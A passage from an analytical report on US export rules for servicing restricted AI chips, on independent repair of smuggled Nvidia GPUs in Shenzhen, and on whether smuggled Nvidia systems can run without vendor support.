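| Firmware fix | Allowed for the original recipient, without new functions | Prohibited without a waiver | Usually needs a licence |
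| Public driver download | Probably allowed, depending on how BIS classifies the driver | Unclear; depends on what the vendor knows | The vendor may have to block it |
| Engineer's advice | Allowed if limited to operation and repair | Prohibited without a waiver | Usually needs a licence if the information is not public |

### Licensed H200s

Chinese companies may now be able to buy some newer chips lawfully. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to China and Macau.

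The exporter must certify that US customers will not face delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, although it may test a sample of a batch rather than every chip.

BIS's summary of the rule lists no conditions on repairs, spares or technical support, so the general exceptions should apply. If a whole product needs replacing, the owner of a licensed H200 is in a better position than the owner of a 2021 A100, because the H200 clearly meets the requirement that BIS authorised the original export.

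However, BIS can add conditions to an individual licence. If one of them requires a separate licence for any later replacement, the vendor can't use RPL for parts. The limit on supercomputer repairs still applies, and a cluster of about 1,500 H200s would reach it, because the H200 has the same double-precision rating as the H100. Buyers would be wise to ask the exporter to include replacements and an initial stock of spares in the licence application.

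### Why servicing Huawei chips is risky too

Buying Huawei's Ascend chips instead would not necessarily avoid these problems. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025) warns that using or servicing those chips may also violate US rules. It names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and applies to comparable chips from other Chinese companies.

BIS argues that such chips were probably designed with American software or made with equipment that depends on American technology. Huawei would then have needed a licence to send its design to the chip factory, and the factory would have needed one to deliver the finished chips. BIS presumes that at least one of these steps broke the rules, and advises anyone who wants to use the chips to check with the supplier that both steps were authorised. It makes an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse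 its capabilities.

Lichtenbaum compares the guidance to BIS's treatment of aircraft that flew to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. BIS published a list of individual planes, so that companies servicing them could not claim ignorance of a probable violation. The Ascend guidance gives the same kind of notice for whole chip models.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance as prohibiting the servicing of Ascend chips for companies in any country, and thinks the presumption will be hard to overcome. Another firm, Freshfields, likewise concludes in *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that any use of the chips in effect requires a licence.

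The prohibition's reach beyond the chip itself is less clear. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups that updating software on a computer with an Ascend chip counts as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip. They also said that supplying any component for a server with such a chip could lead to enforcement. He calls the legal basis for this position "unclear", since a company that supplies a component for the server is arguably not using or servicing the chip.

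The same question arises when the owner of a lawfully bought server has installed smuggled Nvidia GPUs in it. Supplying a new network card for that server could violate General Prohibition 10 on the officials' view. On the narrower view, the supplier may not be violating it, because the card is unrelated to the smuggled GPUs.

BIS announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US rules. It later removed those words from its press release but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). China's commerce ministry has threatened legal consequences for companies that comply, so a foreign supplier with business in both countries could face US penalties for servicing the chips or Chinese penalties for refusing to.

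The guidance probably makes little difference to Ascend owners in China who get their support from Huawei, because Huawei already operates under US restrictions and has a strong incentive to service its own products. The legal risk is greater for users outside China and for Western companies that supply other parts or software.

### A temporary reprieve for data centres abroad

The latest guidance on servicing concerns Chinese companies outside China, such as a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in Malaysia. The US has required licences for advanced chips going to these companies since November 2023. In January 2025 BIS incorporated most of that requirement into a new worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later it announced it would not enforce that rule. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied.

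BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that this includes servers and other products containing the chips.

That answer could have left some data centres with chips that had arrived without a required licence. The May guidance therefore adds that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips because of that answer, provided they otherwise comply with the export regulations.

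Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or set a timeline. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads the passage as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* calls the enforcement pause a limited, temporary reprieve, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* puts a question mark after "Safe Harbor".

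The question mark seems justified. BIS promised only that operators need not stop "because of this guidance". It did not rule out enforcing General Prohibition 10 against chips with an unlawful history. The passage also doesn't mention vendors. An operator's own technicians can apparently keep repairing its servers, but it is unclear whether Nvidia or Dell may help them.

The reprieve also does not authorise new shipments. BIS told exporters to keep applying for licences unless a listed exception is available. RPL is one of those exceptions, but it requires the original export to have been lawful, which may not be true for some of these data centres. They could keep their existing GPUs running but be unable to get replacements.

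This guidance does not help owners of smuggled chips in China, because it concerns companies operating elsewhere and these owners are not acting consistently with the regulations.

BIS has kept changing other export rules since May. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) list headlines up to October that include looser controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates and new restrictions on critical minerals, but no change to the rules on servicing AI chips.

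## Independent repair of restricted Nvidia chips in Shenzhen

US rules bar Nvidia from knowingly servicing a smuggled H100, but the owner can take it to an independent workshop because buying and repairing such chips is legal in China. Reuters investigated this trade in July 2025. Most other accounts of the workshops rely on its article, which BNN Bloomberg republished.

### The workshops

Reuters interviewed two unnamed repair firms in Shenzhen, a centre of China's electronics industry. The owners of the first had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024. They then set up a separate company for AI chips, and by mid-2025 it was repairing up to 500 a month. The second firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and said it could handle up to 200 a month. Both mostly repair H100s, but also A100s and other chips.

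The two firms said around a dozen companies offered such repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* places all of them in Shenzhen, but BNN Bloomberg doesn't say where the other companies are. The two firms gave only their maximum output, and there are no figures for how many GPUs worked after repair or how long they lasted.

The first firm's advertising shows a test room for 256 servers that imitates a customer's data centre. With eight GPUs per server, the room would hold 2,048 GPUs, as many as the firm repairs in four months, so the firm is unlikely to run short of test space. Long tests are useful because some faults come back after a GPU has passed its first checks, as ByteDance found.

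The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The second charges about 10% of the GPU's original selling price.

At recent rents, a successful repair pays for itself quickly. *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*, a September 2026 price report from Shanghai Metals Market, puts the average monthly rent around Shanghai at 37,500 yuan for an A100 server and 82,500 yuan for an H100 server. Each server has eight GPUs, so the rent is about 4,700 yuan per A100 and 10,300 yuan per H100. Before running costs, a 20,000-yuan repair would pay for itself in a little over four months for an A100 and about two months for an H100. If the customer will rent only a complete server, one broken GPU stops the income from all eight, and the repair pays for itself in about two weeks or less. Repair prices may have risen since 2025, but they would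 have to rise several times over to make repair not worthwhile for the owner.

### What wears out

Repeated heating and cooling can eventually crack a GPU's solder joints. The GPU package and the circuit board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the solder balls between them. Under the Coffin–Manson relation, a common engineering rule, the number of cycles that solder survives is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the temperature swing, so a 40°C swing does about four times as much damage per cycle as a 20°C swing. A GPU that runs continuously goes through fewer large swings than one with an intermittent load, although it cools whenever a job is interrupted.

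A cracked joint may lose contact at one temperature and regain it at another. The server then stops detecting the GPU under load and detects it again after the GPU has been idle, so the fault is easy to mistake for a software problem.

The power stages, which convert the server's supply to the roughly one volt that the GPU chip needs, are another weak point. An H100 module draws up to 700 watts, so its power stages must deliver several hundred amperes. If a transistor in one of them burns out, the GPU may crash under load or fail to start.

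Tom's Hardware also lists dried-out thermal paste, bent or oxidised connector pins and ageing HBM. Rarer faults include cracked chips and delamination of the interposer, the thin slice of silicon that connects the GPU chip to its memory. Tom's Hardware infers parts of this list from general knowledge of such hardware rather than from the workshops' records, so the list doesn't show how common each fault is.

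### What a workshop can repair

Server makers usually replace whole assemblies. For example, Lenovo's service manual *The H100/H200 GPU Model components* calls for trained technicians to replace the complete GPU baseboard. An independent workshop can't order a new baseboard from Nvidia, so it has to repair individual components.

Repair starts with finding the fault, which may not be in the GPU. *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축* (최, 2026) describes how Google does this in its own data centres. An AI server has more than 100 replaceable parts, a fault in one can set off alarms in several others, and replacing the wrong part means repeating hours of tests. If two GPUs that share a PCIe switch disappear at once, Google's diagnostic software treats the switch as the most likely cause. In a trial that included 225 H100 repairs, the software shortened the average H100 repair by 18.3%.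 A workshop that receives only the GPU doesn't have this information from the rest of the server.

Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an undated marketing page, describes a typical repair in more detail. Ensei is a Hong Kong company that repairs H100s and H200s in Japan for $2,000 to $8,000. Its technicians X-ray the board to find cracked joints, then remelt the solder or replace the solder balls. They also replace power transistors and mend broken circuit tracks. Afterwards they run the GPU under load, and the company gives a 90-day warranty. It turns away boards with severe corrosion or a cracked substrate, the base layer of the GPU package.

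The table combines these accounts. The last column is a judgement about what a well-equipped workshop can do, because nobody has published success rates.

| Fault | Typical symptom | Repairable in a workshop? |
|---|---|---|
| Dried-out thermal paste | GPU overheats or slows down | Yes |
| Damaged connector | GPU missing, or an unreliable link | Usually |
| Burnt-out power transistor or capacitor | GPU crashes under load or doesn't start | Usually, with a generic part |
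| Broken track on the circuit board | Varies | Often, with a fine wire |
| Cracked solder under the GPU package | GPU disappears and comes back | Often |
| Circuit board beyond repair | GPU doesn't start | Only by moving the package to another board |
| Faulty HBM stack | Repeated memory errors, failed row remapping | Doubtful |
| Cracked GPU chip or delaminated interposer | GPU is dead | No |

Reuters also lists fan repair among the services. The workshops are probably repairing the fans of servers or gaming cards, because Nvidia's standard A100 and H100 cards have no fans of their own and rely on the server to blow air through them. Tom's Hardware instead takes the fan repairs as a sign that the workshops handle A100 and H100 cards.

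Delta's operators replaced six GPUs. Four didn't boot, and two had faulty memory. A workshop could perhaps have repaired some of the four that didn't boot, if the cause was a failed power stage or a cracked solder joint rather than a dead chip.

### Can workshops replace HBM?

Memory faults are the most likely to require a new part, so the workshops' value depends heavily on whether they can replace HBM. Reuters reports only that they diagnose and repair "GPU memory" faults.

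Replacing memory on a gaming card is much easier, because the memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU. Soha's *Chiếc RTX 5060 Ti bị bẻ cong gần như gập đôi* describes a gaming card that was bent almost double in a car crash. A Chinese technician known as Brother Zhang got it working again by straightening its frame and replacing one broken memory chip. Such repairs still take special skills and equipment, and Engadget's *When is it worth investing in a graphics card repair* advises ordinary owners to buy a new card if the fault is in the GPU or its memory.

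Inside an H100's package, thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the interposer, and hardened resin fills the gaps between the bumps. Replacing a stack is a job for a chip-packaging plant, because a technician would have to remove it without damaging the interposer or the neighbouring chips, then bond a new one in exactly the right place. The workshop would also need a working stack, and US rules restrict HBM sales to China.

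Ensei nevertheless claims to replace individual HBM stacks by "BGA rework". A ball grid array (BGA) is the pattern of solder balls that attaches the whole package to the circuit board. BGA rework can lift the package off the board, but it doesn't reach the much smaller bumps inside the package. Ensei gives no test results or success rate, so its claim is not good evidence that anyone can replace HBM outside a factory.

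Workshops may still be able to fix some memory errors with ordinary circuit board repairs. The data lines between the GPU chip and its HBM stay inside the package, but the memory gets its power from the board. A failing power stage or a cracked solder joint could therefore cause errors that look like bad memory.

### Spare parts and second-hand servers

Generic parts such as capacitors and power transistors are the easiest to find. Even Ensei, which works in Japan, buys its components through suppliers in China. A workshop can get a GPU package only by taking it from another GPU.

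A technician can sometimes make one working module from two broken ones by moving a sound package from a ruined board to a good board whose own package is dead. Chinese workshops already do similar work in bulk with gaming cards. The Geek's *Видеокарты RTX 5090 не достаются геймерам* describes workers removing the GPU and memory chips from new RTX 5090 cards and soldering them to different boards with slimmer coolers, so that more cards fit in a server. The article repeats an estimate of thousands of cards a day, which it describes as unconfirmed. An H100's package is more complex, but the method of moving it is much the same.

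Cannibalisation helps less if most broken GPUs have faulty memory. Workshops could reuse the circuit boards but not the packages, so they would have plenty of spare boards and few packages to put on them.

An owner can also buy complete second-hand machines for parts, but these have become expensive. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that A100 servers had tripled in price and cost up to $82,000. Telepolis.pl's *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt*, which cites the Financial Times, gives the same peak price in yuan, 600,000, and says prices have tripled since late 2025. It attributes the increase to stricter US action against smuggling and to Chinese customs officers holding up even chips that had export approval.

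Quotes were higher still in September, when sellers were asking 1.15 to 1.35 million yuan for a server with 80-gigabyte A100s and 134,000 yuan for a single card, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Prices didn't necessarily double over the summer, because these are asking prices and the June figure may refer to the cheaper 40-gigabyte version.

Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* reports that in October a seller offered two used A100 servers at 1.16 million yuan each, tested but without a warranty. A module with eight of the same GPUs had cost 870,000 yuan in September, so the GPUs account for about three quarters of the server's price. According to the report, most A100s on sale are refurbished second-hand units. Some of them may already have been through a repair workshop.

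A 20,000-yuan repair costs 15% as much as a replacement A100, which sells for 134,000 yuan. Repair looks even cheaper relative to replacement for an H100. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* lists a server at 3.4 million yuan, or 425,000 yuan per GPU including a share of the server, although this is a single quote. High prices make almost any repair worth trying, but they also make it too expensive to take apart a working GPU, so workshops have to get their packages from broken ones.

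Demand for older chips was still rising at the end of 2026. In December, 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that Shenzhen resellers had run out of servers with the newer B300. Buyers who wanted a machine immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. State institutions also buy from suppliers that are not authorised Nvidia distributors. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a research institute under China's industry ministry that awarded such a supplier a contract for four A100s.

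### How many restricted chips are in China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. This physical count is more useful for studying repair than the H100-equivalent figures common in press reports, which measure computing power and can count one newer chip as several older ones. In H100-equivalents, the median estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

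Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a central value of 25%. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. It used a range of 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and mostly 204 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

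The two results are fairly close, but both rest on a guess about what investigators and journalists missed.

Trade records give a partial check on how many restricted chips have reached China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. The US think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

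In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and said that recent court cases involved less than half of 1% of controlled products. The spokesperson also mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries. Half of 1% of 20 million is 100,000 GPUs, and court cases don't include undetected smuggling, so Nvidia's statement is compatible with a stock of smuggled GPUs in the hundreds of thousands.

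The workshops' potential market also includes chips that were imported legally. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that China legally received about one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024 alone, mostly reduced-performance models. Many of their owners, like those who bought A100s before the 2022 ban, may turn to independent workshops once their warranties expire.

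More restricted chips may enter China. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* (November 2026) describes plans for several new data centres with H100s and H200s, including one in Gansu with about 3,072 Nvidia processors. The Gansu tender documents don't show whether the processors have arrived.

### Repair capacity and need

If all twelve firms could repair as many GPUs as the two that Reuters interviewed, their capacity would be

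12 firms × 200 to 500 GPUs a month × 12 months ≈ 29,000 to 72,000 GPUs a year

TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* extrapolates similarly from the larger firm. The result is probably too high, because both firms gave their maximum output and the other ten may be smaller. The two firms alone could repair up to 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year.

The need for repairs depends on how many chips are in use and how often they fail. The table uses Epoch AI's low, median and high counts of smuggled chips and assumes that all of them are still in use.

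| GPUs needing repair each year | 211,000 chips | 466,000 chips | 1.09 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,100 | 4,700 | 10,900 |
| 3% | 6,300 | 14,000 | 32,700 |
| 9% | 19,000 | 42,000 | 98,000 |
| 20% | 42,000 | 93,000 | 218,000 |
| 50% | 106,000 | 233,000 | 545,000 |

The 1% rate is slightly above the rates at which Delta's operators replaced GPUs. The 3% and 9% rates come from GPU and memory interruptions in Meta's jobs. The 3% is from the later job, and the 9% is from Llama 3, where many of the GPUs were probably not permanently broken. The 20% and 50% rates correspond to one repair every five years and one every two years, based on Reuters' industry sources, who said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

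With the median stock, twelve firms could keep up as long as no more than 6% to 15% of GPUs needed repair each year. The two known firms alone could handle 1.8%. Repair capacity would be more than sufficient at the failure rates measured at Delta, but far too low at the rates the industry sources describe.

Those sources' estimate is probably too pessimistic for the whole stock, since people in the trade mostly hear about GPUs that have broken. But it suggests that the need for repairs could grow quickly as the chips age. Epoch AI's median estimates are that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. If every chip needed a first repair, spread evenly between its second and fifth years, the 2024 chips would need about 56,000 repairs a year from 2026, and the 2025 chips another 93,000 a year from 2027. The total, about 150,000 a year, would be twice the workshops' highest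 estimated capacity.

The workshops' output also gives a rough indication of the failure rate. By Epoch AI's median figures, China had roughly 300,000 smuggled chips by mid-2025. If twelve firms had been repairing 29,000 to 72,000 GPUs a year, their annual repairs would have been equivalent to 10% to 24% of that stock, much higher than any rate recorded at Delta. Some of the work must have been on lawfully bought A100s, and some must have been minor repairs that would not count as a replaced GPU at Delta. Most of the firms also probably repair fewer than 200 GPUs a month.

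More repair capacity helps only with faults that workshops can fix. Suppose an owner has 1,000 H100s and 3% of them break each year. If half of the broken GPUs have faulty HBM and workshops can fix only the other half, the owner loses 15 GPUs a year, however many workshops there are.

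## Smuggled Nvidia systems running without Nvidia's support

On 24 June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that building data centres from smuggled Nvidia products was a dead end. If he is right, smuggling matters much less than a count of smuggled chips would imply. Taken literally, his claim means that smuggled systems never do much useful work. A weaker reading, more plausible but harder to test, is that they work for a while but cost more and decline faster than supported ones.

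### Nvidia's reasons and interests

According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), Huang described advanced data centres as integrated systems that need trusted hardware, software and networking as well as continuing support. He said Nvidia would not support or repair diverted products, so their buyers would have trouble getting them to work.

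Nvidia had been making this argument for at least a year. Blaze News' *$1B worth of cutting-edge AI chips from NVIDIA sold* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson calling data centres made from smuggled products "a losing proposition". RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that Nvidia also gave Bloomberg an economic reason in July 2025, which was that Chinese buyers could get Huawei's chips locally instead.

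Nvidia would benefit if people believed that smuggled servers fail without its support, whether or not they do, because a Chinese company that expects them to fail is more likely to buy an approved chip. China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, or $19 billion.

The claim also helps Nvidia in Washington, because chips need less tracking if smuggled ones are useless. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led successful lobbying in 2025 against a bill that would have given US customers priority for AI chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

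In 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it." He blamed companies far down the supply chain, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His testimony is good evidence that smuggled computers exist, because the admission was against Nvidia's interest, but he doesn't describe how well they run in either account of the hearing.

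### B300s in China Telecom's network

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 B300 GPUs at internet addresses in China. It found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool that some operators had left open to the internet without a password. The tool reads each GPU's model, unique identifier, temperature, utilisation and errors, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

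A GPU appears there only if the server is on, the driver is working and the GPU responds, so the 32 B300s were operational at that moment. If they were in China, their owners had got Nvidia's latest hardware and software running without authorised support.

The Nvidia B300s found on Chinese IP addresses may not have been in China. The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caveat that a proxy or tunnel could route traffic from hardware elsewhere through China. Lava also said that the finding did not establish an export violation. Lava's post didn't name China Telecom, the state-owned carrier that The Information linked to the addresses. Since China Telecom sells internet access, the servers could belong to one of its customers. This evidence therefore doesn't support Tom's Hardware's claim that the chips are in China Telecom's own server racks.

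The 32 GPUs would fill only four eight-GPU servers. Lava's wider count for China was 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 374 from the Blackwell generation. About 86% of the Blackwell GPUs were in groups of eight, which suggests roughly 40 servers. Earlier scans, between March and May, had found 1,967 GPUs in China. Both counts depend on which operators left their monitors exposed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the number of GPUs in China had more than doubled.

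The published results don't include error rates or running times. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when scanned, so a GPU that responded was not necessarily in use. Repeated scans could in principle show how long unsupported GPUs last, because the tool reports errors and a permanent identifier for each GPU. But a GPU might also disappear from the scans because someone has since put it behind a password.

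### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined models released by Chinese companies. His report of 12 November 2026 linked six of them, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. All six have public weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Before training, software fills a model's weights with numbers that look random but are computed entirely from a starting value called a seed. The GPU splits this task among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats a simplified example from DePue, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers end up at positions 1, 41 and 81.

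Training overwrites most of a model's initial weights but leaves some intact, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training data. The surviving weights can reveal the number of processing units in the chip that generated them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

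DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout. By his statistical model, the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385. In tests on real chips, a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced the preserved weights of the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

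A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same layouts, but DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies.

Outside checks have been limited so far. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but he didn't name the researchers. By mid-November, his public code covered only five sets of weights, which didn't include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

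The analysis is still strong evidence that these companies had access to Blackwell chips, but much weaker evidence against Huang's claim. A developer could create the starting weights on one system and train on another. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could also have been in a data centre abroad. A lawful data centre in Malaysia can get full support from Nvidia, so a model trained there would not be evidence about smuggled systems.

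US officials have said that some of the chips were in China. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior official said DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* gave the number of chips as several thousand. The US government alleges that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented others abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The officials have not published technical evidence of the chips' locations.

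If DeepSeek trained a large model in Inner Mongolia, Huang's claim, taken literally, is false. DePue estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, though he has little confidence in the GPU numbers.

Even a successful run would reveal little about how the hardware holds up over several years. Suppose that a job uses 3,000 GPUs for 75 days and permanently loses them at 3% to 9% a year, the range derived from interruptions in Meta's H100 jobs:

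3,000 × (0.03 to 0.09) × 75/365 ≈ 18 to 55 GPUs

That is less than 2% of the cluster, and an owner could replace it from a modest reserve of spares. A lack of replacements would matter much more over several years and several models.

### What buyers and lenders are willing to pay

In June 2026, a B300 server cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the US list price, according to The Next Web. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they expected the machines to fail within weeks. The price also reflects scarcity, because prosecutions in the US and Taiwan had made smuggling harder.

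Rents give a rough idea of how long the buyers need a server to last. An H100 server rented for 82,500 yuan a month in September, or about $11,500. If a B300 server earned three times as much, it would take

$1,000,000 / (3 × $11,500) ≈ 29 months

to recover the price, before electricity and repairs. Some buyers want the computing power for their own models, so rent may understate its value to them. But anyone who buys to rent out is betting on more than two years of operation without a warranty. Too few B300s have been running that long for the bet to have been won or lost.

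Lenders have also accepted restricted hardware as collateral. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, describes loan documents for equipment at a Shanghai data centre. One company pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, for a loan of 96 million yuan. Another listed a GB200 server when it borrowed 90 million yuan, and disclosed 32 servers with H200s at the site. The first company had also advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s.

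The lenders evidently thought the equipment had value. The documents show that it had been installed, but not how often it breaks down or whether the rack has ever run a large job.

### Software without a support contract

Owners of smuggled chips can still download Nvidia's driver, CUDA and the monitoring tool DCGM, but firmware is harder to get. The exposed B300s were already running DCGM.

| Software | Usual source | Effect if updates stop |
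|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and CUDA | Public download | Bugs and security holes remain, and newer libraries eventually stop working |
| DCGM and its exporter | Public download | Monitoring may miss new types of fault or be open to attack |
| Open-source software for running models | Public repositories | Little at first, until new versions require a newer CUDA |
| Firmware for GPUs, switches and boards | Server maker, or Nvidia's support portal for DGX | Faults remain, and parts may have mismatched versions |
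| Management controller firmware | Server maker | Attackers may gain control below the operating system |

The monitoring tool needed a security patch in 2026. Lava found that an attacker could crash it by sending many requests at once, and that this could also slow the jobs on the server. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and fixed it in version 4.8.2. An owner of smuggled GPUs can install that fix without contacting support.

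Firmware flaws are harder for owners of smuggled systems to fix. The vulnerability listing *HGX and DGX B300* records a medium-severity flaw in a B300 microcontroller from March 2026. A flaw in the management controller could do more damage, because this small computer can change start-up settings and install firmware even when the server is off. Nvidia warns that attackers who take it over can stay in the system in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect. Isolating the controller from outside networks reduces the risk but doesn't remove the flaw.

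Firmware can also contain ordinary bugs. Unlike the driver bug behind Meta's GSP timeouts, a bug in the firmware of a switch or GPU board might last for the life of the machine. The owner would then have to work around it, for example by restarting the affected servers or avoiding the jobs that trigger it.

Repairs can make the problem worse. A server rebuilt with boards from several others may have boards with different firmware versions. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* notes that such differences make the same job succeed on one server and fail on another for reasons unrelated to the job. An owner who keeps good records can find a mismatch but may be unable to install the same version on all the boards.

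Access to support also depends on the machine's maker and history. The Shanghai rack came from Gigabyte, and other servers pledged by a related company came from Super Micro and Dell, so their owners would need firmware from those companies. In a US case against a Super Micro co-founder, prosecutors allege that smugglers used heat guns to swap serial numbers. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, some buyers have machines whose labels don't match the maker's records, which could prevent them from getting even routine help.

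New models often run on software that Nvidia doesn't control. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro well on Nvidia GPUs from the day it was released. These programs still rely on CUDA, so their users will still eventually depend on Nvidia.

Nvidia's retirement of older GPUs gives some idea of what happens when owners can no longer get new versions of CUDA. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100, a data centre GPU from 2017. The last drivers to support it are the 580 series, for which Nvidia plans security fixes until 2028. V100s still run existing programs, but their owners can't use libraries that require CUDA 13.

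The V100 had CUDA support for about eight years. On the same schedule, the A100 would lose support around 2028 and the H100 around 2030, even for customers with a support contract. An owner who lost access to Nvidia's public downloads today would face the same limits years earlier and without the final security fixes. For now, missing firmware and spare parts are more likely than a lack of new libraries to cause problems for smuggled GPUs.

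### Why racks may need more help than servers

Huang's description of an integrated system fits a GB300 NVL72 much better than an eight-GPU server. The rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 processors, is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. It uses liquid cooling (GSMinfo, *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*). An eight-GPU B300 server can be air-cooled, and the US supplier Dataknox (2025) advertises one that fits into existing data centres.

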